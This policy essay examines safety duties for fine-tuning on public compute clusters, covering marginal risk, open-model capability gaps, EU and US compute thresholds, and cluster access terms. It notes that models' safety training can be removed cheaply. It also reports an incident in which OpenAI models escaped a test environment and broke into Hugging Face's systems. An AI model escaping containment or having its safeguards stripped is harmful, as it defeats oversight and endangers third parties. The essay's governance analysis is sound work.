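In their 2023 *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues pointed out that computing hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is centralised, easy to quantify and hard to duplicate. A host knows who its users are and how many GPU-hours they use, and it can stop their jobs, but it knows much less about what a job is teaching a model. Training a model to speak Estonian and training it to stop refusing harmful requests can look alike in the logs, and the second job may take only a few hundred GPU-hours of a much larger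 allocation. The host's best opportunity to refuse work is therefore at the application stage, when it depends on what applicants disclose. Heim and Anderljung suggested spot checks to see whether projects were using their computing time as promised.

Both papers recommend stricter duties for projects that use more computing. This makes sense for models trained from scratch, because more computing generally produces a more capable model. It works less well for fine-tuning, where the capability comes mostly from the original training by another organisation. A project that uses little computing can therefore end up with one of the most capable open models in the world. Whittlestone and colleagues were mainly concerned with large-scale development at leading companies, so their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a university group training an adapter.

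Heim and Anderljung expected researchers to rely increasingly on adapting existing models, but they also predicted that companies would become more reluctant to let people download their models. They wanted the NAIRR to host models itself, so that researchers could study and tune them through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. Their prediction about downloads was wrong, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes a surge of openness in 2026. The proposal is still useful, because a host could offer this kind of access to a tuned model that it did not want users to publish.

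Few people dispute that developers cannot recall weights once they are released. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter defending open models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the same fact to argue against open frontier models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Bengio and colleagues add that websites can deter many casual misusers by taking a model down, but that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. A host therefore has to act before the tuned weights leave the cluster.

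### Marginal risk

The remaining premise, that some tuned models could help cause serious harm, is the hardest to assess. A tuned model may be dangerous without making the world much more dangerous, if people can already download something just as bad. Marginal risk is the risk an action adds to what people could already do without it. For a host, it can be written as:

marginal risk = risk if the host supports the project − risk if the host refuses it

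The second term includes models already public and anything the team would do on another machine. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much this comparison can matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI found it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which is worrying in absolute terms. But other open models did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what was already available.

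A host should usually compare a tuned model with the best open models, because a company can monitor and ban the users of a closed model. The gap between open and closed models still matters because it indicates how soon models with today's most advanced capabilities will be available to download. Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about four to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many kinds of tests. The difference was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills alone in October.

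The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert around 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

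These figures probably understate the gap between open and closed models a little. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models on material close to the public questions. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April. Soon afterwards, a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

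Suppose a project tuned an open model until it matched the best closed models at hacking. If the current gap holds, other open models would match them in about six months anyway, so the host could delay the spread of that capability by roughly that long. The delay may be worth having, because defenders who knew that such a tool was coming could use the time to speed up their updates. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

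Most tuned models are far less capable than frontier models. An 8-billion-parameter model tuned on Estonian adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already download. A specialised biology model is harder to judge, because it could surpass general-purpose models at one hazardous task while being worse at everything else. The gaps in general ability and hacking are little help in assessing that risk.

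Assessing marginal risk one project at a time can also mislead a host. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten successive models raised a risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%. This could happen on public clusters when projects build on each other's tuned models. A host can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the original developer's release.

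### "A determined person needs no public cluster"

The most obvious objection to safety duties is that no rule on a public cluster will prevent people from removing a model's safety training elsewhere. This is correct but does not settle the question. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training for under $0.20.

But users who weaken a model's safeguards by accident have no reason to avoid a required test of the model, and most would probably want to know the result. The objection also barely applies to projects that give a model new hazardous skills, because adding such skills can take far more data and expertise than removing refusals.

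A host can also refuse to help with malicious tuning as a matter of its own conduct, even if the refusal makes little difference to the outcome. A university chemistry department would not make a nerve agent for a stranger just because the stranger could get it elsewhere. This argument supports a basic prohibition, which costs almost nothing, but it is a weaker reason for expensive monitoring, which has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

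### Academic freedom and small teams

Safety reviews take time from researchers who have little to spare and give officials another reason to reject work they dislike. Both early proposals were meant to limit this burden. Heim and Anderljung would have asked small projects only to describe their plans and agree to a code of conduct. Whittlestone and colleagues thought their recommendations would not affect most AI research.

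This answer is less convincing for fine-tuning, because a project that uses little computing can still produce a dangerous model. Exempting every small project would miss some of the riskiest ones, but reviewing every project thoroughly would overwhelm the host's staff and users. The host needs a criterion other than project size, such as the base model's abilities or the subject of the training data. The frequency of review also matters, since requiring approval for every experiment would have slowed the Estonian project badly, while a single review at the start would have been a minor inconvenience.

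The threat to academic freedom is harder to dismiss. Heim and Anderljung give the generation of large amounts of political content as an example of suspicious activity, but a political scientist who studies propaganda might need to do that. Gomes discusses a more extreme form of control, in which chips would enforce rules about their own use, and cites warnings that governments could use it to watch or shut down inconvenient research. A cluster's rules are much milder because a rejected researcher can look for another machine, though that may not help much in a country with only one large public cluster.

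Gomes proposes independent audits, rules that expire unless renewed, and a right to challenge decisions. These would suit a cluster too. A host could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let someone outside management hear appeals. Defining the harms narrowly would also help, because "material help with a biological attack" leaves officials less room for abuse than "socially harmful uses".

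### Open models in research and defence

The joint letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 argues that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety, a stronger claim than that openness is worth its risks. According to the letter, closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many people can examine a model, they can find its flaws and develop better safeguards. The letter calls on governments to provide more computing for researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Its signatories include EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but most are companies, many of which make money from open models or the hardware that runs them.

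Bodies with less commercial interest in the argument support parts of it. AISI says that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights. Fine-tuning on public clusters is one of the main ways academics can do such research.

Open models can also help defenders during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) puts the number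 of recorded attacker actions at more than 17,000 and cautions that a single incident cannot show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

None of this justifies rejecting every duty. The letter opposes prohibition, and testing tuned models before release prohibits very little. The incident does count against a blanket ban on tuning that reduces refusals, because a security team may need a model that will discuss real attacks. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure could keep an approved model on their own computers without necessarily publishing it. A host could similarly allow the training but restrict who receives the resulting model.

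### Governing misuse where it happens

Some people would rather focus on defending likely targets. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* endorses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. On this view, organisations should prepare for attacks because someone will have the tools whatever a supercomputing centre decides.

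Bengio and colleagues list many defences of this kind. Companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and organisations can keep offline backups or divide their networks so an intruder cannot reach everything. These measures deserve far more money than cluster rules because they protect against every attacker, including those who have never used a public cluster.

These defences cannot fully replace safety duties on a cluster, however. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related threats. Defences also take time to put in place. As Commey points out, a model may write a security patch quickly, but the patch protects nobody until someone has checked it and users have installed it. Duties on a cluster cost little by comparison and can give defenders some of that time, though only for the few projects that would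 have made open models more capable than the best already available.

### Who would move to another machine

The displacement objection is that strict rules will push users towards commercial clouds and other places where nobody reviews their work. Gomes argues more generally that restrictions without a supervised alternative drive people to less visible channels. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

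University researchers may not behave like smugglers or office workers. Gomes' argument also leaves room for cluster rules. He expects that monitored computing, combined with subsidised access, would keep more activity where someone can audit it, and a public cluster with reasonable conditions would offer both. His warning applies mainly to hosts whose conditions are so burdensome that free computing is no longer worth the trouble.

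Commey's model helps to show who would leave. He studies the release of models, but the same reasoning works for access to a cluster. Restriction only delays people until they find a substitute. If finding one takes an average of 1/λ years, the probability that someone is still without one after t years is:

P = e^(−λt)

For illustration, Commey assumes rates that give well-resourced adversaries an average wait of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting, as would nearly all casual misusers, who have few other options. Commey finds that the best policy depends heavily on the numbers chosen.

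How long a cluster's refusal delays a user depends mostly on the project. If renting equivalent GPUs takes a week on average, there is only about a 1% chance that the user is still waiting after a month. If the user needs a grant that takes a year on average to obtain, the chance is 92% after one month and 61% after six.

The table shows the estimated cost of five jobs on rented GPUs. The figure for GLM-5.3 is the one reported earlier. The others are based on a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour and, except for Lucie, on H100s at 20% utilisation.

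| Job | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards | $1,200 |
| All experiments in the Estonian project | $54,000 |
| Training Kimi K3.1 Pro on 48 billion tokens | $73,000 |
| Continued pretraining of Poro 2 | $170,000 |
| Training Lucie from scratch | $1 million |

The displacement objection is very strong for removing refusals, because almost anyone who wants to remove them can afford to do it elsewhere. Even the size of the strongest models is only a modest obstacle. Commey notes that Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it, but renting that many at the same price would cost $112 an hour.

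The objection is much weaker for large continued pretraining. A government or a rich criminal group could find $170,000, but most university groups could not do so quickly. These groups would therefore have good reason to accept a safety test that used a tiny fraction of their allocation. An outright refusal would stop honest groups for months and barely slow a wealthy attacker. For projects of this size, hosts should generally set conditions rather than refuse.

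Sensitive data can tie a project to a particular machine even if the computing is cheap. A hospital may have approved one secure cluster for its patient records, and moving them to a commercial cloud could require new contracts and ethical approval. The medical team would probably stay even if the host wanted to test the team's model. But the lack of alternatives also makes the team vulnerable to unreasonable demands, so the right to appeal matters most for such teams.

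Expert support is another reason to stay on a public cluster. Heim and Anderljung observed that academics and students often lack the engineering skills and infrastructure to work with large models. Renting GPUs does not solve that problem, but many public centres have specialists who can get a difficult training program to run. Those specialists may also learn what a team is training its model to do, which the host could not tell from the logs.

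## Which legal compute thresholds reach a fine-tuning run

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU and three American states use such thresholds to decide which developers must document, test or report on their models. A project on a public cluster can pass the lowest threshold by training a model from scratch, but fine-tuning projects almost never pass the threshold that applies to them. A host that wants safety checks on fine-tuned models will usually have to require them itself.

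### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform many different tasks, as most language models can. The Act sets no compute threshold for deciding which models qualify, so the European Commission (2025) set one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission based the figure on models with about one billion parameters.

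The compute threshold is only indicative. A model above it does not count if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. The wording also does not cover models of DNA and proteins, because they generate neither language nor pictures, although some could be more hazardous than a chatbot.

The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 waives the first two duties for most models with open weights and a free licence. None of the four duties involves testing whether the model is dangerous.

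Safety duties begin at the second threshold. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. The Commission can also put a model in this category for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users.

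The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment mainly postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models kept its original start date of 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU mainly gained time. Hosts can still use the figures above but should check them periodically, because the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation.

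The high-risk rules have no compute threshold. Mills notes that an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. A university that fine-tuned a small model to mark exams could therefore have these duties, even if it used very little compute.

### The one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines also treat someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that this test is indicative too, that it never applies to the original developer, and that the modifier's duties cover only the modification. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that businesses making small changes should not be unduly burdened. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects modifiers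 to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes about the same compute per token as the original training, so a project passes the rule's threshold of one third of the original compute only if it uses more than one third as many tokens. Adapter tuning takes about a third less compute per token, so it passes the threshold only if it uses more than half as many tokens.

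Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a project that retrained the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion to become a provider. The Finnish project Poro 2 used 165 billion, or 1.1% of Meta's total, and the Estonian team used 0.3%. Both projects were large by the standards of public clusters.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot find or estimate it, the guidelines instead set a fixed threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.3 × 10²⁴) for original models that pose systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP (3.3 × 10²²) for others.

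The lower value can change the outcome. The first formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original training of Llama 3.1 70B, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The threshold for fine-tuning it is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Poro 2 used only about 3% of this amount. But if nobody had been able to estimate Meta's compute, the fine-tuning threshold would have been 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and Poro 2 would have used twice that. Before it starts, a project should therefore record what is known about its base model's training.

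Choosing between the two fixed values can also be difficult, because the choice depends on whether the base model poses systemic risk. The table applies the first formula to the five leading open-weight models described earlier.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
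| Tencent Hy4 | 50.2 billion | 33 trillion | 330 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 25 billion | 67 trillion | 670 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | 1,040 trillion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it were trained on about as much text as Llama 3.1. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would need seven times as much text, so it may well be below the threshold despite being one of the best open models available. The same could be true of GLM-5.3, despite its hacking skills. These estimates leave out reinforcement learning and the computing used to generate training data, either of which could be large. Even so, the most capable open models do not necessarily exceed the threshold, and a modifier may have no reliable way to find out whether a particular model does.

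### Research exemptions in the EU

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

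Together, these provisions exempt nearly everything a research group does on a cluster from the Act's model rules. A group that deliberately trained a model to misbehave, studied it and then deleted it would have no duties under those rules, however much compute it used.

The position is less clear once the group publishes the weights. If anyone can download the model and use it for any purpose, it is hard to argue that it exists solely for research. The university might instead argue that it never placed the model on the market, because the Act defines that as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", although the definition also covers models given away free. This second argument is stronger for a purely academic release than for a project with an industrial partner or a spin-off company.

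This uncertainty matters little for most tuned models, because the group would not be a provider under the one-third rule anyway. It matters more for models trained from scratch. Apertus, the Swiss model that the Estonian team adapted, has a 70-billion-parameter version trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far above the first EU threshold and almost two thirds of the second.

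### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate "frontier models", which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the three definitions as materially identical. A federal executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

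| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, safety frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| University exemption | None | Academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state | None |
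| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A company therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. If it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would make the result a frontier model.

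The duties apply to a "frontier developer", and under the California definition, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. When a university fine-tunes such a model, its work adds to the model's total compute, but the original company's compute does not count towards the university's total. New York copied this wording. Illinois has a shorter version, covering a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and the natural reading is the same.

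All frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce such risks. The compute test exempts large universities, many of which have revenues well above $500 million and so would not be exempt under the revenue test.

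New York's exemptions are the most relevant to public research compute. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a version of the state's main AI safety law, exempts academic research and the Empire AI consortium, a group of universities and research institutions that shares a publicly funded AI computer. The governor signed this version in March 2026 after negotiations with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

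Those negotiations also removed a provision of the act that covered "distilled" models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Teams often tune open-weight models this way, using a stronger model to write the training examples. If the provision had survived, the law might have covered some tuned models even though they used little computing of their own.

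The state laws address modification by outsiders indirectly. They require the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of deploying a frontier model, and they define "deploying" as making the model available for others to use, copy or modify. A company that published a frontier model's weights would arguably have to consider what other people might do by fine-tuning it. But this duty may not currently apply to any model that a public cluster's users are likely to choose. By the estimates in the table of open models, even Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach 10²⁶ operations.

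### Researcher, university or host

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name. For most academic projects the provider would be the university, since it employs the researchers and its name appears on the model. An individual can also be a provider, so a doctoral student who releases a model from a personal account might be responsible for it.

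The host normally would not be the provider, because it supplies computing time and releases no model. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model stored on a website is the developer who uploaded it, not the website. A host's position changes if it helps to build a model, as CSCS, which runs Alps, did when it developed Apertus with two Swiss universities. Under the guidelines, the coordinator of such a collaboration is usually the provider, although the consortium itself may be in some cases. The partners should agree in writing who the provider is before they release anything.

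Under the American laws, the person who trained the model or initiated the training is responsible. That fits the research team or its university better than a host that only ran the job, though the statutes do not directly address computing providers.

New York and Illinois also limit "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations. This definition covers private universities but probably not state ones. National laboratories are harder to classify because some have private operators. Argonne, a federal laboratory in Illinois, is run by a limited liability company, a type of organisation that Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explicitly lists. The classification would matter only if a laboratory trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Even then, Illinois's main civil penalties apply only to developers that pass the revenue test.

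### What an allocation can reach

A host can convert each legal threshold into GPU-hours with the second formula. An H100-generation GPU has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation, which is good but achievable, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The last column is based on a single job using about 5,300 of Isambard-AI's 5,448 processors.

| Legal line | FLOP | GPU-hours | Time on Isambard-AI |
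|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifier of an ordinary model with unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²² | 23,000 | 4 hours |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 70,000 | 13 hours |
| EU, modifier of a systemic-risk model with unknown compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 18 days |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7 million | 55 days |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | 70 million | 18 months |

The EU rules are relevant to British researchers because the Act also covers foreign providers who place models on the EU market. A British grant of 10,000 GPU-hours provides about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table. With 150,000 GPU-hours, or 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a group could train a small general-purpose model from scratch and exceed the first EU threshold. It could also exceed the lowest threshold in the table if it spent the whole grant modifying a model whose training compute can't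 be estimated.

A very large grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours provides 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 60% of the compute at which someone modifying a model at the systemic-risk threshold becomes a provider, and a fifth of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch. All the FLOP figures for grants are upper limits. They would be half as large at 20% utilisation, and most projects also spend much of their allocation on experiments that do not contribute to the final model.

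Fine-tuning runs can be far below these thresholds. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100,000 tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 100,000 operations, or 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about 80 million times smaller than the 3.3 × 10²⁴ threshold. One GPU could do that much arithmetic in under two minutes for about five cents, although holding the model in memory would take several GPUs.

Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, at the reported cost of $1,200, would be a much bigger job, but it would still use only about 10²¹ FLOP, less than one three-thousandth of that threshold. It would fit into the smallest of the three grants with more than 9,000 GPU-hours left over.

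### What thresholds are good for

Compute thresholds were designed to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, not to catch projects like these. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available measure for this purpose because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and regulators can express it as a single number. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler see a threshold as a first filter that should lead to a proper assessment of the model, not replace one.

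A high threshold also exempts small developers. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $12 million, and 10²⁶ about $120 million. Anyone who can spend that much on one model can probably also afford lawyers and safety testers. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what regulators care about, but every developer would need to run difficult tests to find out whether it applied to them.

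These advantages apply to models trained from scratch. For example, a host can use the table above to tell a team, months before its new model exists, that the model will probably count as general-purpose in the EU.

### Why they miss fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model gets most of its abilities from its base model, so the modifier's compute is a poor guide to what the model can do. The one-third rule, which is based on that compute, does not measure how capable the resulting model is or whether the modification made it more dangerous.

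A project that uses more compute can pose less risk. Training Poro 2 took about seventy times as much compute as removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would, but it only improved an older, weaker model's Finnish.

Regulators could lower the thresholds, but a threshold low enough to cover a two-minute run would cover practically every AI job on the machine. They could also add the base model's compute to the modifier's. The rules would then cover any project that tuned a sufficiently large model, even one that used a small adapter to teach it Welsh. This would focus attention on the most capable base models, but it would impose a developer's duties on hundreds of harmless projects. It would also miss capable models trained with relatively little compute, which may include some of the leading open ones.

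These efficient models are a growing problem for compute thresholds in general. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most recent capability growth to better algorithms and says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

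backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count. If so, many of Anthropic's models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The company may still be a frontier developer, since "most" leaves room for its strongest models to have used more. It also publishes safety information about models that the laws may not cover. But legislators chose 10²⁶ to identify the most advanced models in the world, and it seems to have missed several of them within a year of California's law taking effect.

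The disclosure also casts doubt on forecasts of how many models the thresholds will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 will exceed 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. Forecasts like these rely heavily on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for other companies as well as Anthropic, the thresholds will cover fewer models than expected.

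Better algorithms will also bring more capable models within reach of public clusters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. Soon after that, training it would fit within a grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours. This is a rough extrapolation, and university groups may not learn the best methods as soon as companies discover them. But a fixed threshold will tend to miss increasingly capable models unless someone lowers it.

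Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, as a possible alternative to compute. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to agree on when to slow down. It would capture the benefits of better algorithms, but it would not help with fine-tuning because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the training that comes after pretraining. That later training is the part a cluster's users are most likely to change.

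The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need further legislation. The law also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the review is meant to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so it is unlikely to extend them to academic fine-tuning.

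The same law's provisions for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI, may be more useful. If the state funds the work, a group of academics, union representatives and other experts will plan the cluster. Their report must recommend how the cluster should choose its users and projects. It could also propose safety conditions for fine-tuning there without changing the 10²⁶ threshold.

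## What cluster access rules already require

A host can regulate fine-tuning without new legislation, because its users must accept a contract before they can log in. These contracts already cover lawful use, exports and the publication of results, but they contain very little about what a tuned model can do.

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* apply to Isambard-AI. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers an American programme that grants researchers time on machines at many institutions. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lets academics apply to do AI research on the EU's supercomputers. Some of these machines, including Finland's LUMI (2026), Bulgaria's Discoverer and Slovenia's Vega (HPC Vega, *General Terms of Use*), also have their own terms, so a researcher who gets time on one through a European call may have to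 satisfy two sets of rules.

| Cluster or programme | Permitted purpose | Military use and exports | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | The approved project, normally one with a UKRI grant; no commercial use | Users answer for UK and US export control | Users must disseminate useful results |
| EuroHPC, AI for Science | Scientific research that relies on AI models, with a focus on "ethical" AI | An earlier AI call barred military use of results | Open science |
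| LUMI, Finland | Research and innovation, unless the host agrees otherwise | Separate document on export restrictions and sanctions | "Should be public" |
| Vega, Slovenia | Mainly publicly funded research and innovation | Civil applications only | Open to public and private users |
| Discoverer, Bulgaria | The approved project or contract, including commercial civilian work | No military or weapons-related applications | Open research and innovation results |
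| ACCESS, US | Open research, education and training; no use for financial gain | Users must obey export-control law | Research "intended for publication" |

UKRI is Britain's main public funder of research.

Most hosts tie access to a particular project. The *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* for Baskerville, a machine at the University of Birmingham, limits access to approved research, education, innovation and related work. CINECA (2024), the Italian centre that hosts the Leonardo supercomputer, defines access through a project with an authorised budget.

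Access terms that limit computing time to an approved purpose can also help with safety. If a team gets time to teach a model Estonian and spends some of it removing the model's refusals, it has probably broken the terms, even if the host never wrote a rule about refusals. But this works only if the approved description is specific, because a project approved for "research on language models" could do almost anything.

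### Isambard-AI's terms

A researcher accepts Bristol's terms by clicking a button or by using the machine. The contract binds the researcher's institution, and the researcher guarantees that they have the authority to agree to it. A junior researcher who accepts the terms can therefore make a university responsible for everything that happens under the project's accounts.

Users must comply with the EU AI Act "where relevant", and with any British laws on AI. The University of Bristol offers information about the machine to help them comply, but takes no responsibility for whether they do. The Act's rules on AI models seldom apply to fine-tuning, so this clause does little to make fine-tuned models safer.

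Another clause, which could matter more, requires users to run AI in accordance with "any governmental guidance, regulations and/or law". Guidance is normally optional, but here users have agreed by contract to follow it. If the British government published advice on testing fine-tuned models, Isambard-AI's users would arguably have to follow it, without any change to the terms. They might have trouble finding that advice, because the clause directs them to the Office for AI, which the government absorbed into its science ministry in 2024.

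Users must also supply information about their work if Bristol has to pass it to UKRI, a court or another public authority, or reasonably asks for it to check that they are following the terms. This includes information about their "Material", which means anything they transfer to the machine and any results they derive from it. On a natural reading, that covers the base model, the training data and the tuned model. Bristol can therefore ask a lot about a fine-tuning project, but because the terms have no rule on the safety of tuned models, it would have to connect its questions to some other duty.

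Bristol also relies on users' answers in any due diligence assessment, and users guarantee that those answers are accurate. If the assessment asked whether a project would change what a model refuses to do, a false answer would breach the contract.

The terms let Bristol halt a program or slow a data transfer to protect its legitimate interests, the machine or other users' work. Bristol can suspend users if it or UKRI suspects them of breaking the terms. It can close an account for a material breach, or if it reasonably decides that someone's use of the machine poses a security risk to "any third party". That could include a project building a hacking tool, even if the project never threatened Isambard-AI itself. To stop such a project, Bristol would have to close the account before the user copied the weights elsewhere.

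The terms protect Bristol from most of the cost if something goes wrong, generally capping its total liability at £1,000. Claims about personal data have a separate limit, and there is no limit where the law forbids one or for death or injury caused by Bristol's negligence. The cap is part of a contract with users, so it would not normally bind an outsider harmed by a tuned model. But the user's institution also agrees to cover Bristol's costs if an outsider makes a claim over the institution's use of the machine, so Bristol could try to recover the money from the university that trained the model. Universities therefore have considerable financial reason to check the models their researchers train, if they know about these clauses, while Bristol has little.

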